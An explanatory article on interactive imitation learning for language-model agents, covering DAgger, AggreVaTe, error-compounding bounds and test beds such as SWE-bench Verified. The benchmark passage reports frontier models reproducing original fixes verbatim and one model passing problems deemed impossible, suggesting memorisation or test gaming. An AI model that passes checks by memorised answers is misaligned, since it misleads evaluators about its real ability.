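# Interactive imitation learning and expert correction for language-model agents

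## How language-model agents imitate an expert, and why errors compound

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the student, learns a task by copying an expert, which may be a person or a stronger model. In its simplest form, the expert performs the task many times, and training makes the student more likely to do what the expert did in each recorded situation. In interactive imitation learning, the student also attempts the task itself, the expert supplies the action it would have taken in the situations the student reached, and the student trains on those answers. Researchers now apply this method to language-model agents, which carry out tasks such as repairing software or ordering goods on a website. Whether the extra step is worthwhile depends on how well the corrections keep mistakes from compounding and how much time and money the expert's answers require.

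### One repair, turn by turn

A language-model agent is a language model running in a loop. On each pass the model receives the text of everything that has happened so far and writes some reasoning and a tool call, for instance a command to open a file. A surrounding program executes the command and appends the output to the text. One such pass is a turn, and the full sequence of turns in one attempt is a trajectory, or rollout. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, write the task description as $x$, the agent's output at turn $t$ as $a_t$ and the environment's reply as $o_t$. The agent's next turn is then a draw from a policy $\pi$, a rule that gives a probability to every possible action in a given state:

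$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t), \qquad s_t = (x, a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$$

The state $s_t$ in this notation consists of the history and the condition of the environment, since the same command can give a different output after the agent has edited a file.

*Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) includes a real example. A user reports that yamllint, a program that checks configuration files, disregards the `ignore` setting when it is a list of file patterns instead of a single string. The student is a 32-billion-parameter (32B) model trained on 2,000 recorded trajectories of the expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It lists the repository's Python files, searches them for the word "ignore", and opens the right file, `config.py`, along with two others. A competent programmer might start the same way.

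Then the student starts reading the files again in blocks of fifty lines. It requests lines 200 to 250 of a file with 236 lines, gets an error message, and retries with the right range. After finishing `linter.py` and `config.py`, it writes, in nearly the same words as before, that it will now look at `linter.py`, and starts over. After 29 turns it has changed nothing. One of the two faults is in lines 114 to 119 of `config.py`, where the code accepts only a string, and the student has by then displayed those lines at least twice. The researchers hand the attempt to the expert at that point, and the expert reads the rest of the file, identifies the fault and fixes it.

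### Behaviour cloning and its loss

The student in this example had learned by behaviour cloning, which is supervised training on complete expert demonstrations. For language models it is a case of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the general name for training a model to raise the probability of given target text. Li and colleagues write the objective as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi_e},\; \tilde a \sim \pi_e(\cdot \mid s)} \big[ \ell(\theta; s, \tilde a) \big]$$

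where $\theta$ stands for the student's adjustable weights, $\pi_e$ for the expert's policy and $d_{\pi_e}$ for the distribution of states that the expert visits. The loss $\ell$ is the cross-entropy. An expert turn $\tilde a$ consists of $m$ tokens (words or pieces of words), and the loss adds up how improbable the student finds each one:

$$\ell(\theta; s, \tilde a) = -\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log \pi_\theta(\tilde a_j \mid s, \tilde a_{<j})$$

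An expert token adds about 0.1 to the sum if the student gives it probability 0.9, and about 4.6 if the student gives it probability 0.01, so training corrects the student most strongly on the expert tokens to which it gave the lowest probability.

A trajectory also contains text that the student has no reason to learn to write, such as file listings and error messages. Training code therefore masks the environment's text, which stays in the student's context but doesn't count toward the loss. Because each turn's context is the earlier part of the same trajectory, a single pass can compute the loss on all the expert's turns. Every prediction in that pass follows a history the expert produced, so the objective doesn't measure what the student would do after a history of its own.

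Demonstrations vary in quality, and researchers usually filter them by rejection sampling, which means keeping only the trajectories that pass an outcome check. In software repair, the check is a set of unit tests, small programs that test whether the code behaves correctly. Because the check covers only the final result, a trajectory with many wasted steps can still pass. Lauffer and colleagues found successful trajectories in their training data in which the agent had looped on easy problems. They added a simple second filter, which drops any trajectory with the same action three times in a row or twenty or more file-reading commands in a row. It removed 8.5% of the samples for their 7B student and 3.6% for the 32B student. Leaving those samples in lowered the share of tasks solved by 6 percentage points at 7B (on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of repair tasks) and 3.6 points at 32B (on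 SWE-bench Verified). A long run of nearly identical actions supplies many nearly identical training targets, which teach the student to loop.

### How errors compound

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, begin with a deliberately simple model of a long task. Each step succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, and the agent never repairs an error. It then completes $t$ steps with probability $p^t$, and the length of task at which its success rate drops to $s$ is

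$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

An agent that is 99% accurate per step has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% accuracy, that rises to about 693 steps, so small gains in accuracy can matter a lot. But the formula assumes that errors are independent and never repaired. Real agents' errors are not independent, and agents do repair some of them (the yamllint student corrected its line range at once).

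One reason is covariate shift, the difference between the states in the training data and the states that the student meets when it acts on its own. The problem predates language models. ALVINN, a neural network of the late 1980s, learned to steer a van from recordings of human drivers. Human drivers stay close to the middle of the path, so the recordings didn't show how to get back from its edge. The yamllint student had a similar problem, because an expert that finds the fault in a few turns doesn't demonstrate what to do after searching the same files twice without success. A first mistake leads the student to states that the training data covers less well, where a second mistake is more likely. In the worst case, total error grows with the square of the task's length. Lauffer and colleagues measured a gap between student and expert trajectories that widens over most of the attempt, even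 for students trained on the expert's demonstrations.

For a language-model agent, the shift comes from both the environment and the agent's own output. A bad edit changes the code that later commands act on. The agent's output also becomes part of its later input. *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0*, a minimal agent program, appends every step to a single list of messages and gives the model that list at the next turn. An agent in a program of this kind can undo a bad edit, but it can't remove the sentence in which it decided that the fault must be in `linter.py`, so that sentence remains in the model's input at every later turn.

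Sinha and colleagues tested whether earlier errors left in the context do harm by themselves. They gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers, then one word per turn, and asked for a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. By turn 15, however, even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs. The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors. They scored each turn by whether the model had updated the previous total correctly, so an inherited wrong total did not count as a new mistake. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, because of the long context. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the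 history rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Larger models also showed this effect, but "thinking" models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, did not.

The last finding may not hold everywhere. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) put wrong answers into the conversation, either as the model's own earlier replies or as the user's suggestion, and then posed the problem again. Performance fell by 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding across three commercial models, one of which, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could use up to 2,048 tokens for thinking. As the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five, performance fell by at least another 14%. The difficulty of each step also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested the same Qwen3 family on a counter that only goes up by one each turn, and the count stayed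 correct.

None of these experiments involves an agent repairing software. The models in *Pigeonholing* got no outside sign that their earlier answers were wrong, while a coding agent gets error messages and failed tests, which should help. The experiments are therefore better evidence that the mechanism exists than of how large its effect is. The effect is probably not negligible for the small student models used in most work on expert correction, since few of them are thinking models.

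### Three sources of training signal

An agent can learn from demonstrations, from a reward for the outcome, or from expert labels on states that it reached itself. Li and colleagues fit all of these into one objective, which training maximises (leaving out an optional term that limits the size of each update):

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim p_s,\; a \sim p_a} \big[ w(s,a)\, \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \big]$$

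The methods differ in where the states come from ($p_s$), who produces the actions ($p_a$), and how much weight $w$ each action gets.

| Training signal | States covered | Source of the actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstrations | The expert's | Expert | Every token of every turn |
| Outcome reward | The student's own | Student | One verdict per trajectory |
| Expert labels on the student's states | The student's own, often mixed with the expert's | Expert | Every token of each labelled turn |

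Demonstrations give detailed feedback, but they cover the states the expert reaches rather than those the student reaches. Reinforcement learning from outcome reward, used on tasks with a checkable result, trains the student on the states it reaches itself. However, a trajectory of fifty turns earns a single pass or fail, which doesn't show which turn went wrong. A common form of the method has the student attempt each task several times and compares the attempts. If they all fail, the comparison gives no training signal. A student that solves a task one time in twenty will fail all eight of its attempts about 66% of the time, so on hard tasks most of the computation teaches it nothing.

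Expert labels on the student's states combine the coverage of the second method with the density of the first, which is the appeal of interactive imitation learning. (In a related method, on-policy distillation, the expert scores each token that the student generates.) However, these labels are harder to reuse than demonstrations. Any number of students can train on a recorded demonstration, but a label on a student's state addresses a situation that a particular student produced at a particular stage of its training. As the student improves, it stops getting into those situations, and the labels lose some of their value. Each query is also long, because the expert has to read the history before it can answer. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a benchmark page from a research institute that tracks AI progress, notes that token use grows quadratically when an agent passes its whole history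 to the model at each call. An expert that answers at every turn of a long attempt adds this token use to the student's own.

### The test beds

Five kinds of task recur in the experiments. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the report and the code from before the fix, and must change the code so that hidden tests pass. Some of those tests fail until the issue is resolved, and others check that nothing else has broken. ALFWorld is a text game in which the agent types commands to find, clean, heat and move household objects. WebShop is a simulated online shop in which the agent must find and buy a product that fits a written request. HotpotQA consists of questions whose answers combine facts from more than one Wikipedia article, and in the agent version the agent must search for those facts. In Terminal-Bench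 and similar benchmarks, the agent uses a command line to do a job, such as building a program or processing data, and the result is checked with tests.

Most of the evidence on coding agents comes from SWE-bench Verified, but OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. Software engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 16% of the full 500. In one, the tests import a function by a name that the problem description never mentions, so a correct repair fails unless it happens to use that name. OpenAI also got every frontier model it tested to reproduce, for some tasks, the original fix or details of the problem statement word for word, which means the models had seen them in training. OpenAI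 recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation five months later, in July 2026, after finding about 30% of that benchmark's public tasks broken (Ganhotra, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, 2026).

Frontier models have little room left to improve on the older set. Claude Opus 5 leads with 97.0% in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a table from the model-testing company Vals AI, which no longer runs the benchmark on new models. That score leaves 15 failures, so Claude Opus 5 must have passed at least 67 of the roughly 82 problems that OpenAI's reviewers considered extremely difficult or impossible as written, and skill may not fully explain that result.

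The students in the research on expert correction score far below this level. Lauffer and colleagues' best models reach 20.8% at 7B and 40.0% at 32B, and those of Li and colleagues reach 27.3% at 4B and 29.8% at 8B. Model size alone does not explain the gap, since the 27B version of Qwen 3.8 scores 86.0% in Vals AI's table, though with a different agent program. The students' scores are useful for comparing training methods, where students start from the same model and face the same flawed tests, but they do not show the limit of what agents can do. With 500 tasks and a score near 30%, the standard error is about two percentage points, so a lead of three or four points is weak evidence that one method is better unless it recurs at another model size or on another set of tasks.

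## DAgger: labelling the states the student visits

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) worked out how badly a student can do if it trains only on demonstrations. In a task of $T$ turns, each turn has a loss between 0 (faultless) and 1 (wasted or harmful), and $J(\pi)$ is the average total loss of a policy $\pi$. With demonstrations alone, a researcher can measure the student's error rate $\varepsilon$, which is how often it would pick a different action from the expert in the states the expert reaches, but not its error rate in other states.

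### The quadratic bound

As long as the student picks the expert's actions, it stays in states that the expert also reaches. Write $\varepsilon_t$ for its error rate at turn $t$ in those states, so that the average over the $T$ turns is $\varepsilon$. The probability that the student makes its first error at turn $t$ is then at most $\varepsilon_t$. After that error it may be in a state the expert never visited, where $\varepsilon$ puts no limit on further mistakes. At worst, each of the $T-t+1$ turns from $t$ onwards costs 1. Adding up over all the turns at which the first error could happen gives

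$$J(\pi_\theta) - J(\pi_e) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t \;=\; T^2\varepsilon$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the number of turns on which the first error can occur, and the other from the number of turns that error can affect.

Take a task of 50 turns and an error rate of 0.01. If the first error ruins its own turn and every later one, turn $t$ goes well only when the student has got all of the first $t$ turns right, which has probability $0.99^t$. The average number of ruined turns is

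$$\sum_{t=1}^{50}\left(1-0.99^t\right) \approx 10.9$$

The bound is 25, which is higher because it counts all 50 turns as lost wherever the first error occurs. Now suppose the student loses only three turns to each error (for example, the wrong turn and two more to undo it) and then continues with the same error rate as before. It makes half an error per task on average and loses 1.5 turns. In a 100-turn task, the student loses about 37.2 turns if errors are permanent and 3.0 if it can repair them.

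Growth close to the bound does occur. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence and receives its own previous output as input. If it errs 1% of the time when that input is correct, their formula gives about 9.4 expected errors in 50 predictions, compared with 0.5 if errors did not spread.

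### Recoverability and the linear bound

The figure of 1.5 turns depends on the task, in which mistakes must be cheap to repair, and on the student, which must be as reliable after a mistake as before it. Ross and colleagues turned these conditions into a theorem. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected cost from state $s$ to the end of the task if the agent takes action $a$ now and the expert takes every later turn. Let $u$ be the most that a single wrong action can add to this cost in any state the student reaches:

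$$Q(s,a) - Q(s,\pi_e(s)) \le u$$

If the student's error rate is $\varepsilon$ in the states that it reaches itself, then

$$J(\pi_\theta) \le J(\pi_e) + u\,T\varepsilon$$

The bound follows from comparing attempts in which the student takes the first $k$ turns and the expert takes the rest, with $k$ running from 0 (all expert) to $T$ (all student). Raising $k$ by one changes who acts at a single turn. In both attempts the student acts before that turn and the expert acts after it, so the costs differ only if the student picks a different action from the expert at that turn, and then by at most $u$. Adding up the $T$ expected differences gives at most $uT\varepsilon$.

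The factor $u$ measures how hard it is to recover from a mistake, and it is 3 in the example where mistakes are easy to repair. If the expert can get back on course within a few turns of any mistake, $u$ stays small however long the task is. But if a mistake is permanent, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is quadratic again. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) later weakened the contrast between the two bounds, but that contrast was the original reason for developing interactive methods.

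The theorem requires training to produce a low error rate in the student's own states. Ross and Bagnell had already proposed a direct way to do this, called forward training, which uses a separate policy for each turn. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) explains it with a driving lesson. The learner trains a policy for the first decision on ordinary demonstrations. That policy then makes the first decision, the teacher takes the wheel, and the teacher's next action becomes training data for the second policy, and so on. Each policy trains on the same distribution of situations in which it will later act, so it can learn to repair the errors of earlier policies. But a task of 1,000 decisions needs 1,000 policies, trained one after another, and the system isn't usable until the last one is ready.

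Their other proposal, SMILe (Stochastic Mixing Iterative Learning), starts with the expert in control and gradually replaces it with a random mixture of all the policies trained so far. Training can stop at any iteration, but the mixture always includes some of the early, worse policies.

### The algorithm

DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) keeps a single policy and a growing dataset. Ross and colleagues recommend the following version.

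1. Collect demonstrations from the expert and train a first student on them, as in behaviour cloning.
2. At iteration $i$, attempt the task with the mixture policy $\pi_i = \beta_i \pi_e + (1-\beta_i)\pi_{\theta_i}$. At each turn, this means executing the expert's action with probability $\beta_i$ and the student's action otherwise.
3. For every state $s$ in these attempts, record the action $\pi_e(s)$ that the expert would take, whoever acted there.
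4. Add the new pairs $(s, \pi_e(s))$ to the pairs from all earlier iterations.
5. Train the next student on the whole dataset, and go back to step 2.
6. After $N$ iterations, keep the student that performs best on validation tasks.

Most of the expert's answers are never carried out. In the yamllint repair, for example, the expert would write down the command it would run at turn 12, but the student would keep rereading `linter.py`, and the expert would then have to label turn 13 with the student further off course. The dataset fills up with expert labels for states the demonstrations lacked, such as those where the student has already searched the same files twice. Keeping the old pairs stops the student from forgetting how to act in ordinary states while it learns to handle the unusual ones.

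The weight $\beta$ is there because the first students are poor. They can reach states that later students never will, and labels for those states are largely wasted. Letting the expert take some of the turns keeps the attempt closer to useful states, but also closer to the expert's states than an unaided student would stay. Ross and colleagues show that the gap between the distribution of states visited with the expert's help and the unaided student's distribution is at most $2T\beta_i$. Since the gap can never exceed 2, this bound is informative only when $\beta_i$ is below $1/T$, or 2% in a task of 50 turns. The guarantee requires the average of $\beta$ over the iterations to shrink to zero. The simplest schedule sets $\beta$ to 1 in the first iteration and to 0 afterwards, so the expert demonstrates once and only labels from then on.

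### No-regret learning

This loop does not obviously settle down, because each new student visits different states, and labelling those states produces another student. The proof that it works uses online learning, the study of decisions made in rounds. In each round, the learner makes a choice and then finds out the loss for every available choice. The losses can follow any pattern, even one designed by an opponent. Regret is the learner's average loss minus the average loss of the best single choice in hindsight, and an algorithm is no-regret if this difference shrinks to zero or below as the rounds go on. For example, suppose a commuter picks a route each morning and hears the travel times for all the routes each evening. She has no regret in this sense if, over the years, her average travel time is about as low as if she had always taken the best single route.

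In DAgger, a round is an iteration and a choice is a student policy. The loss $\ell_i(\pi)$ is the error that policy $\pi$ would make in the states visited at iteration $i$. If $\beta$ is zero and student $i$ acts alone, the no-regret property is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi_{\theta_i}) \;\le\; \underbrace{\min_{\pi}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi)}_{\varepsilon_N} \;+\; \gamma_N, \qquad \gamma_N \to 0$$

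Each term on the left is the error of a student in the states it visited itself, which is the quantity the linear bound needs. The average of these terms is at most $\varepsilon_N + \gamma_N$, so at least one of the $N$ students must be at or below that level. Here $\varepsilon_N$ is the error of the best single policy on all the collected states together. With enough iterations (on the order of $uT$, leaving out logarithmic factors), some student $\hat\pi$ in the sequence satisfies

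$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi_e) + u\,T\varepsilon_N + O(1)$$

where $O(1)$ is a remainder that does not grow with $T$. Bagnell puts the result as an either-or: either the training problem becomes too hard for the student to fit, or one of the students imitates the expert well over the whole task. It need not be the last one, though in practice he finds that taking the last is usually good enough.

The guarantee also depends on how the student trains. Fitting all past data at every round is called follow-the-leader, and it can fail badly. Suppose that route A takes half an hour longer than route B on Monday, and that from Tuesday on an hour-long jam hits whichever route has the lower total travel time so far. A commuter who always picks the route with the lower total sits in the jam every day, while one who sticks to either route meets it only every other day. Ross and colleagues exclude such cases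 by requiring a strongly convex loss, which curves upward at least as steeply as some parabola, so that one more batch of data can move the best fit only slightly. Linear models with standard losses can meet this condition, but neural networks don't, so the theorem doesn't cover language models. Bagnell notes that DAgger often works well even where the theorem doesn't apply, which he thinks is because many learning algorithms are stable in practice.

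The theorem is also a poor guide to how many labels to collect. The version for a fixed number of attempts per iteration requires on the order of $u^2T^2$ iterations, or 22,500 for 50 turns and $u=3$, ignoring constant factors. Ross and colleagues suggest that a finer analysis could bring the requirement closer to $T$, and they ran 20 iterations in their experiments.

### When the guarantee is empty

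For $uT\varepsilon_N$ to be small, both $u$ and $\varepsilon_N$ must be small. An agent that buys the wrong product in WebShop cannot undo the purchase, so expert labels for later states do not help. Labels for the states before the purchase can still teach the student to avoid the mistake, but demonstrations may already cover those states, so DAgger has less to add in this kind of task.

DAgger can also fail when the student cannot represent the expert's behaviour. Then $\varepsilon_N$ stays high however many labels the expert provides, because no available policy fits them. Bagnell describes a drone that learned through DAgger to fly between the trees of a dense forest almost as well as a human pilot. Its controller reacted only to the current image, so it would dodge a tree, lose sight of it, and then crash into it sideways while avoiding the next one. A pilot who remembers the tree can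 label that state correctly, but a controller without memory cannot distinguish it from a state with no tree there. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) examines several sources of this mismatch. Small students of large language models may well have the same problem if the expert's answer relies on knowledge or reasoning that the student lacks.

### Karts, Mario and handwriting

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games and one labelling task. In one of the games, Super Tux Kart, the student steered a kart at constant speed around a track floating in space, and the game put the kart back in the middle of the track each time it fell off. The student was a linear model that took the screen, shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels, as input and set the steering five times a second. A human expert labelled each image with the correct joystick position. Each of the 20 iterations added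 one lap, or about 1,000 labels.

Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps, because the expert's laps were nearly all alike and contained no examples of recovery. Bagnell reports that it failed three to four times per lap. SMILe still fell about twice per lap after 20 iterations. The DAgger student almost never fell after five iterations and never after 15. Bagnell also rules out two simpler explanations for behaviour cloning's failure. A linear model was adequate for the task, and the student had not merely memorised its data, since it predicted the expert's steering well and its error on held-out expert images was close to its training error.

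At five labels a second, 1,000 labels take a little over three minutes of steering. All 20 laps would have taken the expert a bit more than an hour, and the first five, which brought most of the gain, less than 20 minutes. Behaviour cloning received the same number of labels, so the improvement came from which states the expert labelled and required no extra expert time.

In Super Mario Bros., the student had to run and jump through randomly generated stages within 60 seconds. The expert was a near-optimal planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the results of future actions exactly. The student received 27,152 yes-or-no features of its surroundings and recent actions, and used linear models to decide which of four buttons to press. Each iteration added 5,000 labels, for a total of 100,000 over 20 iterations. A program can easily produce that many, but a person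 labelling at the game's speed would need about five and a half hours.

The cloned student often got stuck against an obstacle because the planner always jumps from a distance, so its demonstrations never showed what to do right in front of one. With DAgger, the student reached those positions, received labels for them, and learned to free itself. On stages about 4,200 to 4,300 long, it covered an average distance of 2,980 when the expert acted only in the first iteration, and 3,030 when the expert's share of the steps halved at each iteration. Ross and colleagues suspect that this gap of under 2% arises because the expert's occasional moves break up the many early samples of Mario stuck in one place. The student learned much more slowly when the expert's share fell by only a tenth at each iteration, which left the expert still taking about 14% of the steps in the last one. DAgger also did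 better than SMILe and SEARN, an older method that mixes policies in a similar way to SMILe.

The handwriting task comes closest to what a language model does, since each output becomes part of the next input. The student read about 6,600 handwritten words letter by letter, with its guess for the previous letter as an extra input. Reading each letter separately gave 82% accuracy. Training with the correct previous letter gave 83.6%, and DAgger, which trained on the student's own previous guesses, gave 85.5%. The modest gain is unsurprising, because only 26 of the 154 inputs depend on earlier guesses and a misread letter doesn't change the image of the next one. DAgger also needs no extra labelling here, because the correct letter is the same whatever the student guessed before.

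Together, the experiments are good evidence that labelling the student's states can fix a specific failure, the lack of recovery examples, which more demonstrations don't fix. The experiments also suited the method, because the models were linear, mistakes were mostly easy to repair (a fallen kart goes back on the track), and the experts could provide labels at every step.

### AggreVaTe: learning what a mistake costs

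DAgger treats every disagreement with the expert as equally bad. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, illustrate the danger with a road along a cliff. Once a car has gone over the edge, the expert steers straight, which is very easy to imitate. A student that drives off the cliff at the first of 50 decisions and agrees with the expert from then on has an error rate of 2%. Another student might differ harmlessly from the expert five times and arrive safely, but its error rate would be 10%, which is worse by DAgger's measure.

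Their alternative, AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), uses the cost of what happens after an action. In each attempt, the student acts until a turn $t$ chosen at random. It then tries one exploratory action $a$ in its current state $s$, and the expert takes over and finishes the task. The total cost from that turn to the end, $\hat Q$, gives a single training example $(s, t, a, \hat Q)$. As in DAgger, the examples from all iterations accumulate. A simple way to use them is to fit a function $Q_\theta$ that predicts the cost, and let the student choose the action with the lowest prediction:

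$$\min_\theta \sum_{(s,t,a,\hat Q)\in\mathcal D}\big(Q_\theta(s,t,a)-\hat Q\big)^2, \qquad \pi_\theta(s,t) = \arg\min_a Q_\theta(s,t,a)$$

An action that sends the car over the cliff now has a very high cost, while a harmless difference in steering has almost none. In the limit of many iterations, the extra cost compared with the expert is now at most $T\varepsilon_{\text{class}}$, where $\varepsilon_{\text{class}}$ is the average cost per turn that the best available policy adds by not choosing the lowest-cost actions. The new bound drops the factor $u$ because $\varepsilon_{\text{class}}$ already includes the full cost of each mistake.

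These examples take a lot of expert work. In a 50-turn task, the expert takes an average of 24.5 turns to finish an attempt, which yields one number about one action. With DAgger, each answer from the expert labels a state. Exploration adds to the work. If the exploratory action is chosen uniformly at random, the bound grows with the square root of the number of possible actions. Mario has 16 button combinations, while a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has $10^{500}$ possible turns of 100 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. Li and colleagues' variant for language-model agents therefore borrows the handover from student to expert, but trains on the expert's turns instead of on learned costs.

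Ross and Bagnell also describe a case where AggreVaTe fails. Suppose two roads lead to the same place, a short, narrow one between cliffs and a long, safe one. The expert can drive the narrow road, so it has the lower measured cost. The student may have no policy that can drive the narrow road, even though it could drive the safe one. AggreVaTe then teaches the student to take the narrow road, where it eventually falls. This happens because the costs measure how well the expert would do from a state, which is misleading if the student is much weaker.

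### When student and expert are language models

The key assumption of this approach, according to the lecture slides *Interactive IL*, is that the expert will answer at any time and in any state. This is often unrealistic for human experts, and researchers need rules for when a person should step in. A language model can answer at any point, but it has to reread the history for every label, whereas the human expert in Super Tux Kart looked at one image. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, labelling all 50 turns of an attempt means giving the expert about 1.2 million tokens of input. Caching the shared beginning of each query avoids much of the computation, but not all of it.

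Task length is no longer fixed either. In Li and colleagues' experiments, an attempt ends when the agent declares that it has finished or reaches a maximum number of turns. So $T$ depends on the student's behaviour, and a student that gets stuck in a loop produces more states than one that solves the problem quickly. If the expert labels every state, a large share of the labels come from loops, much as the early Mario data filled up with samples from the same few obstacles. A student that stops too early leaves the later stages of the task with few labels. AggreVaTe's random handover needs adjusting too, since the halfway turn isn't known in advance. Li and colleagues draw the number of student turns before the handover from a schedule that shifts towards larger numbers as training proceeds.

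Errors are also harder to define for language-model agents. In Mario, the student makes an error when its button presses differ from the expert's. Two language-model turns of a few hundred tokens almost never match word for word, even when both open the same file for the same reason, so the $\varepsilon$ in the bounds would be close to 1 if every mismatch counted as an error. The cross-entropy loss rewards text similar to the expert's, so part of the training may go toward imitating the expert's phrasing rather than its decisions.

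An isolated expert turn has no outcome to check. Rejection sampling works on demonstrations because each one ends in a repository whose tests pass or fail, but a DAgger label is usually an action that nobody executed. The expert may write that it will check the configuration parser before making an edit, but the student then makes its own edit, so no test can show whether the expert's plan would have worked. This hardly mattered when the expert was a near-optimal planner for Mario. A language-model expert fails on many tasks, and its wrong turns enter the dataset alongside the right ones. If the expert finishes the attempt, as in AggreVaTe, the tests apply to the result, but a pass shows only that its turns worked as a group, not that each one was right.

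## The case that demonstrations alone are enough

The quadratic bound takes the student's error rate as given and does not describe how it falls with more demonstrations. Foster and colleagues worked out how far a student falls short of its expert after behaviour cloning on $n$ demonstrations. Under standard theoretical assumptions, the shortfall need not grow with the length of the task, and expert corrections can't improve on this in general.

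### Assumptions and result

Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies the student could learn through training, and $|\Pi|$ the number of policies in it. The central assumption, realizability, is that $\Pi$ includes the expert's policy. The total loss of an attempt lies between 0 and $R$, where $R=1$ if only passing the tests matters and $R=T$ if each of the $T$ turns can add 1 to the loss. The main result also assumes that the expert is deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in the same state. The expert needn't be good at the task, since the theorem only compares the student with the expert.

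The older analysis has two steps. With probability at least $1-\delta$, cloning on $n$ demonstrations gives an error rate per turn of at most about $\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$. An error rate of $\varepsilon$ can then cost up to $RT\varepsilon$, so the trained student $\hat\pi$ satisfies, leaving out constant factors,

$$J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi_e)\;\lesssim\; RT\,\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

With $R=T$ this is quadratic in the length of the task. For log loss, which is the cross-entropy used in supervised fine-tuning, Foster and colleagues prove instead that

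$$J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi_e)\;\le\; 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

This bound no longer has the factor $T$, so a pass-or-fail task with 200 turns requires no more demonstrations than one with 20, provided that the same $\Pi$ contains the expert in both cases. When every turn can cost 1, the bound grows linearly with the number of turns, which theorists had thought was only possible with interaction. DAgger's guarantee in the same terms is $uT\log|\Pi|/n$, where $u$ is again the most that one wrong action can add to the cost. With $R=T$, this is better than cloning's guarantee only if $u$ is well below 1, but $u$ is normally at least 1 because a wrong action wastes the turn it is taken on.

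### Why the errors need not compound

If the expert and every candidate student are deterministic, student and expert produce the same history on any given bug report until the first turn at which they disagree. We can therefore tell whether the student would ever depart from the expert by checking what it would do at each turn of the expert's demonstration. If it agrees at all 50 turns, its own attempt would be the same 50 turns. So the probability $\rho$ of at least one disagreement is the same on the expert's attempts as on the student's, and covariate shift does not affect the calculation. An attempt with a disagreement falls short of the expert's by at most $R$, so the expected shortfall is at most $R\rho$.

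Suppose there are 1,000 candidate policies and 1,000 demonstrations, and training picks a candidate that matches every demonstrated turn. A candidate that departs from the expert on 1% of tasks passes this check with probability $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.004%. The chance that any of the 1,000 candidates departs this often and still passes is at most 4.3%, regardless of how many turns each task takes.

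The older analysis would allow the same student an error rate of about 1% per turn, then multiply that rate by 50 in case each error falls in a different attempt. But a student with errors spread out like that would depart from the expert on half of all tasks, and a handful of demonstrations would reveal those departures.

Log loss suits neural networks, which give probabilities instead of fixed actions and never fit their data perfectly. Summed over a trajectory, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the expert's whole sequence of actions, so minimising it is maximum likelihood estimation on complete trajectories. Standard theory then bounds the squared Hellinger distance (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between the student's trajectories and the expert's by $2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$, and Foster and colleagues show that the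 shortfall is at most $4R$ times this squared distance.

The log-loss bound also covers imperfect training. If the student's loss ends $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ per trajectory above the minimum, the bound grows by only about $R\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$. But a trajectory's loss is a sum over its turns, so if training always stops at the same excess loss per turn, the excess per trajectory grows with $T$, and so does the bound.

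The formula is also not useful for deciding how many demonstrations to collect, because counting every setting of a 7B model's weights at 16 bits each gives a $\log|\Pi|$ of about 78 billion. The theorem is useful for comparing how the number of demonstrations needed scales.

### A limit on what interaction can add

Foster and colleagues also prove that, for any $n$ and $T$, there is a task with two states, two actions and two candidate policies on which every method, interactive or not, has an expected shortfall of at least a constant times $T/n$. Mistakes in this task are easy to repair ($u=1$), which should make it the ideal case for DAgger.

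For example, suppose one repository in a thousand uses an unusual build tool, and the two candidate policies differ only in the style of command they use at every turn in those repositories. The wrong style wastes the turn but does no other harm. After 1,000 training tasks, there is a 37% chance that no such repository has come up. The student then has to guess, and if it guesses wrong, it will waste all $T$ turns whenever one does come up. Having an expert available during training doesn't help, because the student's actions don't affect when such a repository comes up.

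This worst-case result means that no interactive method can do better for every set of policies, but one could still do better for some of them.

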